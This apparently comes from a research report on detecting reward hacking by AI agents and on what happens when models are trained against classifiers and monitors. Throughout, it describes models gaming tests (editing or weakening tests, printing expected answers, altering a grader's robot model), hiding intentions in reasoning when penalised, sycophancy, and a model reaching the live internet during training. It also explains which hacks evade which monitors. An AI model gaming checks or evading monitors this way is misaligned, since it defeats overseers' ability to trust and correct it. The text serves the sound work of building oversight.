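Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC by only 0.05, but it more than tripled the number of missed hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. AUC understates this loss because false-alarm rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range it covers. A judge that caught no hacks at false-alarm rates up to 5% and every hack at higher rates would still have an AUC of 0.95.

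The average scores are misleading in the same way. Without the reasoning, hacks still averaged 0.82 and honest runs averaged 0.18, but the threshold depends on the highest-scoring honest runs, not their average.

The 44% is an uncertain estimate for a monitor that receives only actions. The honest runs have identical average scores in all three comparisons, so the judge apparently scored them once, with their reasoning intact. Without that reasoning, their scores could fall, or they could rise because innocent explanations would be missing. The 82% may be too favourable because these agents had instructions to hack, and their reasoning may refer to those instructions. An agent that hacks on its own initiative may write less about doing so.

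GPT-5.4 was better at detecting its own hacks than those of the other models. When it saw only the agents' actions, its AUC was 0.95 for its own hacks, 0.93 for Claude's and 0.88 for Gemini's. These results give no sign that it missed hacks it might have attempted itself, but the models may have chosen different kinds of hack, some easier to recognise than others.

### Judging runs alone and in groups

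Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on hacks that were meant to be subtle. Their benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to the safety benchmark for reasoning models of the same name mentioned earlier. It contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, and the agent works honestly in 249 of them. In one of the hacks, the agent changes a time limit instead of making the code faster.

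Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to make the honest conversations hard to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and rejected about a fifth. They agreed well on whether a conversation contained a hack, with a kappa of 0.78.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six models Deshpande and colleagues tested, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it compared several. They define the detection rate as macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising honest work, so these figures are not the share of hacks caught. With this benchmark's mix of conversations, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A judge that never raised a false alarm could score 45% while catching only one hack in eight.

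When Claude Opus 4.5 judged conversations one at a time, every conversation it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the hacks, even though the same model had written them. It also improved the most of any model when it compared conversations in groups of ten.

Comparison probably helps because honest work in the group shows the judge what the agent could have done. In line with this, all the models were better at naming the type of hack when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was. Developers have groups to compare during training, when a model typically attempts the same task several times, but a company checking one agent's work usually has a single run.

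The judges tended to miss a hack if the user had accepted the work or if the agent had openly admitted a weakness in its solution. They often correctly identified tampering with tests, but did much worse on hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information.

Adding more judges may not help much. The three best models gave the same verdict on 90.9% of the conversations Deshpande and colleagues analysed, and a single model run twice gave the same verdict about as often (90.1%). A verdict from another company's model was therefore hardly more independent than a second verdict from the first model, much as Yang found for checks on agents' actions.

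### A judge that did worse than chance

Zheng and colleagues got a far worse result from a model that judged runs alone. It received the task description, the record of what the agent wrote and did, and the final result. Its verdicts were right 36.4% of the time on average over three trials. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than random guessing.

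The test was small. The paper reports 40 runs from 26 tasks, but the two error rates can't both come from 40 runs in total. They fit 40 hacks and 40 honest runs, with 26 hacks missed and 25 honest runs flagged. Even with 80 runs, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 26% to 48%, and it should be wider because several runs share a task. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain an accuracy below 50%, but the exact figure is too imprecise to rely on.

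The choice of tasks probably matters more. Zheng and colleagues ran their main test on 60 tasks chosen because an analysis of the task files couldn't establish whether the agent had hacked. If the 26 tasks came from this group, they were harder than average. Many of the Terminal Wrench hacks were programs that did nothing, which are easier to recognise.

The definition of a hack may also explain some of the judge's errors. Zheng and colleagues count an attempt to use a forbidden route as a violation even if it doesn't affect the score, so a judge that flagged only successful cheating would miss every failed attempt. Flagging every vulnerable task would instead produce false positives on the honest runs.

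The judge also lacked evidence, because the record of an agent's commands doesn't reliably show which files the grader used or where the score came from. In one run, an agent tried to edit stored build files but gave up, and the edit never reached the grader. The agent did cheat, by switching off part of the program that checks mathematical proofs. A judge can't determine which of the two actions produced the score without evidence of what the grader received.

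The gap between the studies looks larger because they use different measures. The AUC of 0.97 in Terminal Wrench measures how well a judge ranks runs, while the 36.4% is based on yes-or-no verdicts, which also depend on the judge's threshold for a "yes". Model strength is a less likely explanation, because the model calls in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation used Claude Opus 5, which is newer than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

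#### Adding records from the test system

BenchShield supplies the missing evidence by recording events in the system that runs the test, including file access, what the agent submitted, what the grader received and where the score came from. Fixed rules check these events, and several language models each examine the events relevant to one question. With this evidence, 96% of its verdicts were right.

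That percentage covers only the 126 of 144 runs on which it reached a verdict. Counting the other 18 as failures lowers the figure to 84%. Of the 60 deliberate hacks, it attributed 50 to the agent, gave no verdict on eight and classified two as honest work on a vulnerable task. It wrongly attributed a hack to the agent in three of the 84 honest runs. Another 34 of the honest runs only executed the task's reference solution, so they were probably easy to recognise as honest.

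The gap between 36.4% and 96% can't be attributed to the extra evidence alone, because the two tests also used different runs and different sets of verdicts, and the judge could abstain in only one of them. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, though the fixed rules need no model and are much cheaper.

### Labels for attempts and labels for successes

A detector learns to flag whatever is labelled a hack in its training data. Jiang and colleagues compared two kinds of label on runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model that wrote solutions to programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns per problem and was told to make the tests pass by any means necessary. It could edit the test file in one setting but not in the other.

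The attempt label is positive if the final files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a program that prints the expected answers without computing them. The outcome label is positive only if the files contain a shortcut, the visible tests pass and a set of hidden tests fails. If an agent deletes one visible test and fails another, the attempt label is positive and the outcome label is negative.

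The choice of label matters a lot when most attempts fail. In the training data with editable tests, 11,003 runs contained a shortcut, but only 294 of them were positive under the outcome label. A detector trained on outcomes therefore learned from more than 10,000 examples to give runs with shortcuts a low score.

Jiang and colleagues compared runs on the same problem, so a detector couldn't do well by recognising which problems were easy to hack. With editable tests, detectors trained on attempts had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.998 for recognising attempts. Those trained on outcomes had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65, and most were far below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank cheating runs as less suspicious than honest ones. The pattern was similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where AUCs were 0.84 to 0.995 for detectors trained on attempts and 0.45 to 0.70 for those trained on outcomes.

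The outcome labels also gave the detectors fewer positive examples, which could have explained the gap. Jiang and colleagues ruled this out by training on 294 positive examples of each kind from the same problems. A detector that reads activations still had an AUC of 0.94 with attempt labels and 0.44 with outcome labels.

Outcome labels harmed detectors much less when the agent couldn't edit the tests. There, 79% of the attempts in the training data succeeded, so attempt and outcome labels mostly agreed, and some detectors had AUCs above 0.99 with either. Outcome labels can be the better choice for an operator who only wants to know which passing results are false. When the agent could edit the tests, most detectors recognised successful hacks better if trained on outcome labels. This evidence is weaker, because 80% of the successful hacks in that evaluation came from three problems.

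### Trained detectors, prompted judges and simple checks

Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on the same 40,552 runs. All the trained detectors in the table learned from attempt labels. The last column covers both settings together.

| Detector | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Hacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations combined with features of the final files | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |
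| Activations only | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Words and word pairs in the final files | 0.946 | 0.967 | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt, no training | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 | – |

Checking whether the test file changed works surprisingly well when the agent can edit it. The check needs no training or language model, and 98% of the hacks in that setting involved such an edit. But the check gives only a yes or no, so its AUC of 0.92 means that its recall is about 84 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate. Roughly one in seven runs without a hack must also have changed the test file. Since only 16% of the runs were hacks, not much more than half of the flagged runs would be hacks. When the tests are read-only, the check is useless because the file never changes.

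The 22 file features distinguish reward hacks better. They include the number of test cases the agent removed and the share of expected outputs that appear word for word in the program. An agent that prints the expected answer 90 without calculating it, for example, would raise that share. When the agent could edit the tests, a simple model that weighs these features did better than the detector that uses only activations.

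Across both settings, these two detectors have almost the same AUC, 0.985 for the file features and 0.987 for the activations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the file-feature detector catches 75% of the hacks and the activation detector catches 92%. Combining them raises the catch rate to 99%, which suggests that they often miss different runs. Averaging a probe with a text classifier helped Anthropic in the same way.

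The prompted judge recognised programs that printed the expected answers, but it was poor at detecting edited tests. When the coding model could edit the tests, the judge caught only 6% of the hacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The judge was the same 8-billion-parameter model that had written the code, so training clearly beat prompting for a model of this size.

The comparison doesn't show that trained detectors beat the strongest general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels, so those labels can't be used to test its accuracy. The trained detectors may also have learned GPT-5.4's labelling tendencies, and the file features overlap with information that GPT-5.4 received when it labelled the runs.

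The hacks may also have been unusually easy to detect. In the read-only setting, 93% of the cheating programs contained a comment mentioning the shortcut. To check whether the detectors depended on the original instructions, Jiang and colleagues removed the sentences that permitted shortcuts. Hacking with read-only tests fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%, or 37 out of 4,000. With their thresholds unchanged, the activation-based detectors caught 70% to 87% of those 37 hacks and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest runs.

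When the agent could edit the tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" from the prompt made no such difference, and the agent still took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs. The same detectors caught 76% to 96% of these shortcuts. They also flagged 1.5% to 3% of the honest runs, up to three times the 1% false alarm rate their thresholds were set for, after only a small change to the prompt.

Simple checks also miss hacks that involve no forbidden edit. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to plan a robot's movements. The agent edited only its own files, as the task allowed. But when the grader ran the program, the program changed the grader's model of the robot, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. A check of the agent's actions for changed test files would find nothing. A judge would have to read the program and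 understand why a movement planner shouldn't alter the model of the robot.

### Reading activations while the agent writes

A probe can check for a hack before the agent has finished, but training it requires suitable labels. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, avoided labelling individual answers. They fine-tuned two variants of each of three open models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and trained a classifier to tell which variant had produced the activations.

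Wilhelm and colleagues' method first converts the model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. A linear classifier for each layer then gives every token a probability of reward hacking, and the average over tokens and layers is the score for the whole answer. They tested the method on model variants that the classifiers had not encountered, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

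These figures are hard to interpret without the share of answers that were hacks. If 80% were, a classifier that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The labels are also weak, because a model trained to hack can still give an honest answer, which the classifier would learn to flag too. The classifier may therefore partly detect the effects of fine-tuning. The experiments also used general instructions rather than coding agents, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Jiang and colleagues.

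Jiang and colleagues labelled what the agent did in each run, and all their runs came from the same model. Their best detector based on activations alone scores every token with a linear formula and averages the eight highest scores, so a few revealing tokens can trigger it even in a long program. Anthropic's production probe, by contrast, smooths its scores so that a single token can't stop an answer.

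The detector's AUC was 0.92 halfway through the agent's final turn, 0.95 after three quarters and 0.99 at the end. These figures don't show that it can catch a hack in time to stop it, because the agent may already have written the shortcut by then, in that turn or an earlier one. Wilhelm and colleagues also found that the signs of hacking during written reasoning were strongest near the start in Llama and near the end in Qwen, so a monitor that checked only the start would work better on Llama than on Qwen.

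A detector can instead read the model's activations after the model has finished and been asked whether it was honest. Jiang and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer of "Yes", then read the activations at the end of that answer. This gave an AUC of 0.99, slightly higher than reading activations during writing, but the check took about 31 milliseconds instead of 3. The extra time matters most during training, when a developer may want to check every attempt and penalise the hacks.

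## What happens when a model is trained against a classifier

A developer who can detect reward hacks during training may also want to penalise them. But once a model's reward depends on the classifier's verdict, the miss rate measured beforehand no longer holds, because it was measured on hacks the model produced when the classifier did not affect its reward. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including hacks the classifier failed to flag.

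### How selection lowers recall

Suppose a coding agent uses two hacks. Hack A rewrites a failing test, and the classifier catches it 95% of the time. Hack B copies leaked answers, and the classifier catches it only 20% of the time. At first, A makes up 99% of hacks, so recall is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 20% = 94.3%

A hack earns a reward only if the classifier misses it. In each round of training, the mix of hacks shifts towards those that passed in the previous round:

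new share of a hack = old share × its miss rate / total of this product for all hacks

Out of 10,000 hacks, 9,900 are type A and 100 are type B. The classifier misses 495 of type A and 80 of type B, so type B makes up 13.9% of the 575 hacks that are missed and therefore rewarded.

| Rounds of training | Share of A | Share of B | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 84.6% |
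| 2 | 27.9% | 72.1% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 21.8% |

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of cases of hack A and 20% of cases of hack B, and each round of training reinforces each hack in proportion to how often it passes. B passes 16 times as often as A, so each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 16. The classifier still catches each hack at the same rate, but its overall recall falls towards 20% as B makes up more of the hacks.

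If hacks make up 10% of attempts throughout, the classifier flags 9.4% of attempts at first and 4.1% after two rounds. The share of attempts with an unflagged hack rises from 0.6% to 5.9%. A developer who watched only the number of flags could mistake the drop in flags for progress.

The example assumes the classifier stays fixed and both hacks earn the same reward when they pass. The model must already use B occasionally, because training can't reinforce a hack the model never tries. Penalising A has no effect on B here, although in a real model it might discourage both. The model also never finds a third hack or a better disguise for A, either of which could lower recall further. A "round" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real training, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its speed.

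### The wedding parties

In one reported case, OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model for too long against a model that scored text for positive sentiment. The trained model ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. It usually introduced the party through a plausible turn in the story. At least once, it ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

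A plausible explanation is that the sentiment model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding earned the highest score however the story began. The sentiment model correctly classified a wedding party as positive, unlike the negated sentences described earlier, but its score didn't measure whether the scene belonged in the story.

The anecdote is a good illustration but weak evidence. The earliest public account appears to be *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by a writer called janus, who heard the story from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Janus introduces it with "It was something like this" and gives no model version, sample texts or scores. All the prompts came from a fiction dataset, so nobody knows whether the model would also have steered other kinds of text, such as business letters, towards weddings. As far as Christiano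 knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further.

In related work published in 2019, OpenAI fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write positive-sentiment continuations of book passages, using people's choices of the best of four. The wedding parties may come from this project, but janus doesn't identify the project in that account.

Janus also describes a better-documented case, for which OpenAI published the outputs. A summarization model was trained for too long against a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It produced summaries in one fixed template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

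### Toxicity scores and human judgement

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured how far a classifier's toxicity scores drift from human judgement. They used three methods to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing training documents with high toxicity scores, steering the model's activations as it wrote, and filtering its outputs with a classifier.

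Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, then scored 25 continuations of each prompt. With all three methods combined, the chance that at least one continuation scored above 50% fell from 44% to 1% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones. These results were 17 and 6 times better, respectively, than the best earlier ones.

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, and their average ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores. But after the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as likely to be toxic were false alarms. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered documents, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 50% contained the word "gay".

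Precision can fall like this even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose 80 of 100 flagged outputs are toxic, and a filter removes 95% of the toxic ones but only half of the 20 false alarms. That leaves 4 toxic outputs and 10 harmless ones, so precision drops from 80% to 29%. Pushing the score down further would then mostly remove harmless text.

The strictest filtering of the training data also harmed the model in ways the toxicity score didn't measure. It left only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third its size. Its predictions worsened most on text about marginalised groups and text in African-American English. Perspective also rated this model's continuations as more toxic after tweets in African-American English than after tweets in white-aligned English, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

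Welbl and colleagues filtered and steered the model but didn't reward it for low classifier scores. Reinforcement learning can optimise a model against a classifier much more strongly.

### Too much optimisation against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this pressure increases. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model gave the "gold" score instead. They used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

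With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The gold scores fit these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting value of zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

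Simple random errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the gold score has four times the variance of the noise. Each extra proxy point then adds 0.8 gold points on average, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must be of a different kind, perhaps larger among the unusual answers that strong optimisation favours.

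Better proxies delayed the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but beyond that, more data and larger proxies improved the gold score. The extra data had to be new, since reusing the same comparisons four times didn't help as collecting four times as many did. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

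Increasing the size of the model under training from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the d at which its gold score peaked or the gap between its proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger model always exploits a fixed classifier faster. But the gold score also came from a model, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

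*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same pattern in methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, so leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. In their simplified mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

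σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. With p = 1, increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million nearly doubles the logarithm but raises the limit by only 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

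A released product has also had this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model endorsed nearly anything users wrote. According to Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this part outweighed the main rewards. OpenAI's metrics had looked good during training.

### When training records can't reveal a hack

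Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they had a gold score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask what a developer can learn without one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for passing an automatic check, called a verifier, such as a set of software tests. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

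The share of correct answers is then

correct = accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are hacks)

Reward can rise while correctness falls. If the classifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of hacks among accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%, accepted correct answers fall from 40% to 36% of all answers. In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

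In the earlier shop example, suppose the discount rule isn't written down and the only test is that a £100 order must cost £90. One program takes 10% off every order, while another takes 10% off only orders of £100 or more. Which program is right depends on whether the shop discounts every order or only large ones. The verifier accepts both programs whichever rule the shop uses, so the model receives the same rewards and changes in the same way.

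Whether an answer is correct affects training only through the verifier's verdict. If the verifier would give the same verdicts under two different assumptions about which answers are correct, the training records have the same probability distribution under both, even if they include every answer, probability and gradient. A monitor that uses only those records must therefore raise alarms equally often in both cases. If it raises an alarm in 80% of training runs with hacks, it also does so in 80% of otherwise identical runs where every accepted answer is correct.

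Knowing that some answers are hacks doesn't reveal which ones, and neither does collecting more of the same records. For any accepted answer, some assignment of hacks and correct answers fits the records but makes the monitor wrong at least half the time. An automatic correction based only on the records can't guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers. In the shop example, suppressing the first program helps under one discount rule and does harm under the other.

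The theorem doesn't rule out the trained detectors described in the previous section, because it covers only monitors with no outside evidence about which answers are correct. Those detectors learned from labelled hacks, and the labels provide such evidence. A language model judge can also use knowledge of what a task normally requires. The theorem further requires a guarantee to hold under every assignment that fits the verdicts, however implausible.

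#### Audits as outside evidence

Moya and colleagues propose audits, which determine whether individual accepted answers are correct. In the shop example, someone could ask the shop which orders get the discount. Each audit rules out every assignment that is inconsistent with its result.

The method uses the audited hacks to make similar answers less likely, and removes the part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so the probability that the correction takes from hacks goes, to a first approximation, to correct answers.

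One experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers resulted in 95.2% being correct.

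This was an easy case for audits. The researchers had planted one kind of hack, so a few audits revealed what most of the others looked like, and the audits were never wrong. The mathematical guarantee requires the audits to cover all the hacks the model produces, although the method worked in the experiment when they covered fewer. Auditing a quarter of the answers would also mean 250,000 audits in a training run with 1 million accepted answers, and only another automatic check could do that many cheaply.

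### Whether to penalise what a classifier flags

A developer could avoid selecting for hacks that the classifier misses by never using its verdicts as a reward. The main argument against this is that training then rewards the model for hacks the developer has already detected.

Suppose the two-hack example also includes honest work, which makes up 90% of attempts and earns a reward half the time. Every hack earns the same reward as a successful honest attempt unless there is a penalty, in which case flagged hacks earn nothing. As before, each type of attempt grows in proportion to how often it earns a reward.

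| Rounds of training | Hacks without a penalty | Hacks with a penalty | Recall with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 94% |
| 1 | 18% | 1.3% | 85% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.4% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 11% | 20% |

The penalty works well at first because it nearly eliminates hack A. But hack B earns a reward 80% of the time and honest work only 50%, so B keeps becoming more common. After ten rounds, hacks are about as common as at the start, though still far below the 99% reached without a penalty, and the classifier misses four fifths of them. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, B would become rarer too. The long-term result therefore depends on whether honest work earns more reward than the best hack the classifier misses, which can't be determined from the classifier's average miss rate.

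The argument for penalties is weaker when the classifier reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for flagged reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. Developers would then lose some of their best evidence, since the judge in Terminal Wrench caught far fewer hacks when it couldn't read the reasoning.

OpenAI therefore has a policy against letting graders, the models that help set rewards, score this reasoning during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that OpenAI broke this policy by accident. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research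 mostly agrees with this analysis in its outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The incidents suggest that some accidental grading does limited damage, but OpenAI still expects that enough of it would make reasoning less informative.

Under the policy, a developer can still penalise cheating that shows up in an agent's actions or final answer. A model can learn to disguise cheating there too, but its reasoning may still reveal it.

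Developers can also use a classifier as an alarm instead of a reward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes run first, then reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and other agents investigate suspicious cases and decide whether to alert a person. In September 2026, this system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

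Using a classifier only to raise alarms puts much less pressure on the model to evade it than using it to set rewards, because the model's updates don't depend on the alarms. But a developer who reruns training with different settings until the alarms stop is still selecting for models that don't trigger them, and may end up with one whose misbehaviour the classifier misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company therefore also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release.

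 This evaluation matters because a quiet alarm can mean either good behaviour or a monitor that no longer works.

### Held-out classifiers, retraining and human samples

A developer who does train on a classifier's verdicts needs another way to measure hacking. One option is a held-out classifier, which never influences the reward. Suppose it catches 60% of each type of hack in the two-hack example and, within each type, its misses are independent of the training classifier's. Of the hacks it flags, the training classifier also flags 94% at the start and 41% after two rounds. The developer can tell from this decline that the training classifier's recall has dropped.

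A held-out classifier works as a check only if its weaknesses differ from the training classifier's. If it also catches only 20% of B, its flags will fall along with the training classifier's and give the same false impression of progress. A developer who repeatedly uses held-out scores to choose between versions of a model also starts to select for misbehaviour that the held-out classifier misses. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with one classifier and evaluated them with another, Perspective, but still needed human raters to discover that most of the remaining high scores were false alarms.

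Retraining the classifier on the hacks it missed can restore recall. If retraining after the second round raises the detection rate for B from 20% to 90%, recall on the current mix rises from 41% to 91%. But B still passes twice as often as A, so further training continues to favour B, as well as any new hack the classifier misses. Retraining therefore has to continue for as long as the model trains against the classifier. It also needs labels from another source, because the classifier would label the hacks it missed as honest work.

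People can supply those labels by checking a random sample of the attempts that the classifier passed. If hacks make up 10% of all attempts and the classifier raises no false alarms, 300 unflagged attempts would include about two hacks at the start and about 18 after two rounds. A sample of this size is enough to reveal the rise in missed hacks, even though the number of flags has more than halved. The reviewers need to know the task's real requirements and have enough time to check the work, because they will label a hack as honest if it fools them too. If the developer then uses their labels for retraining, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new miss rate.
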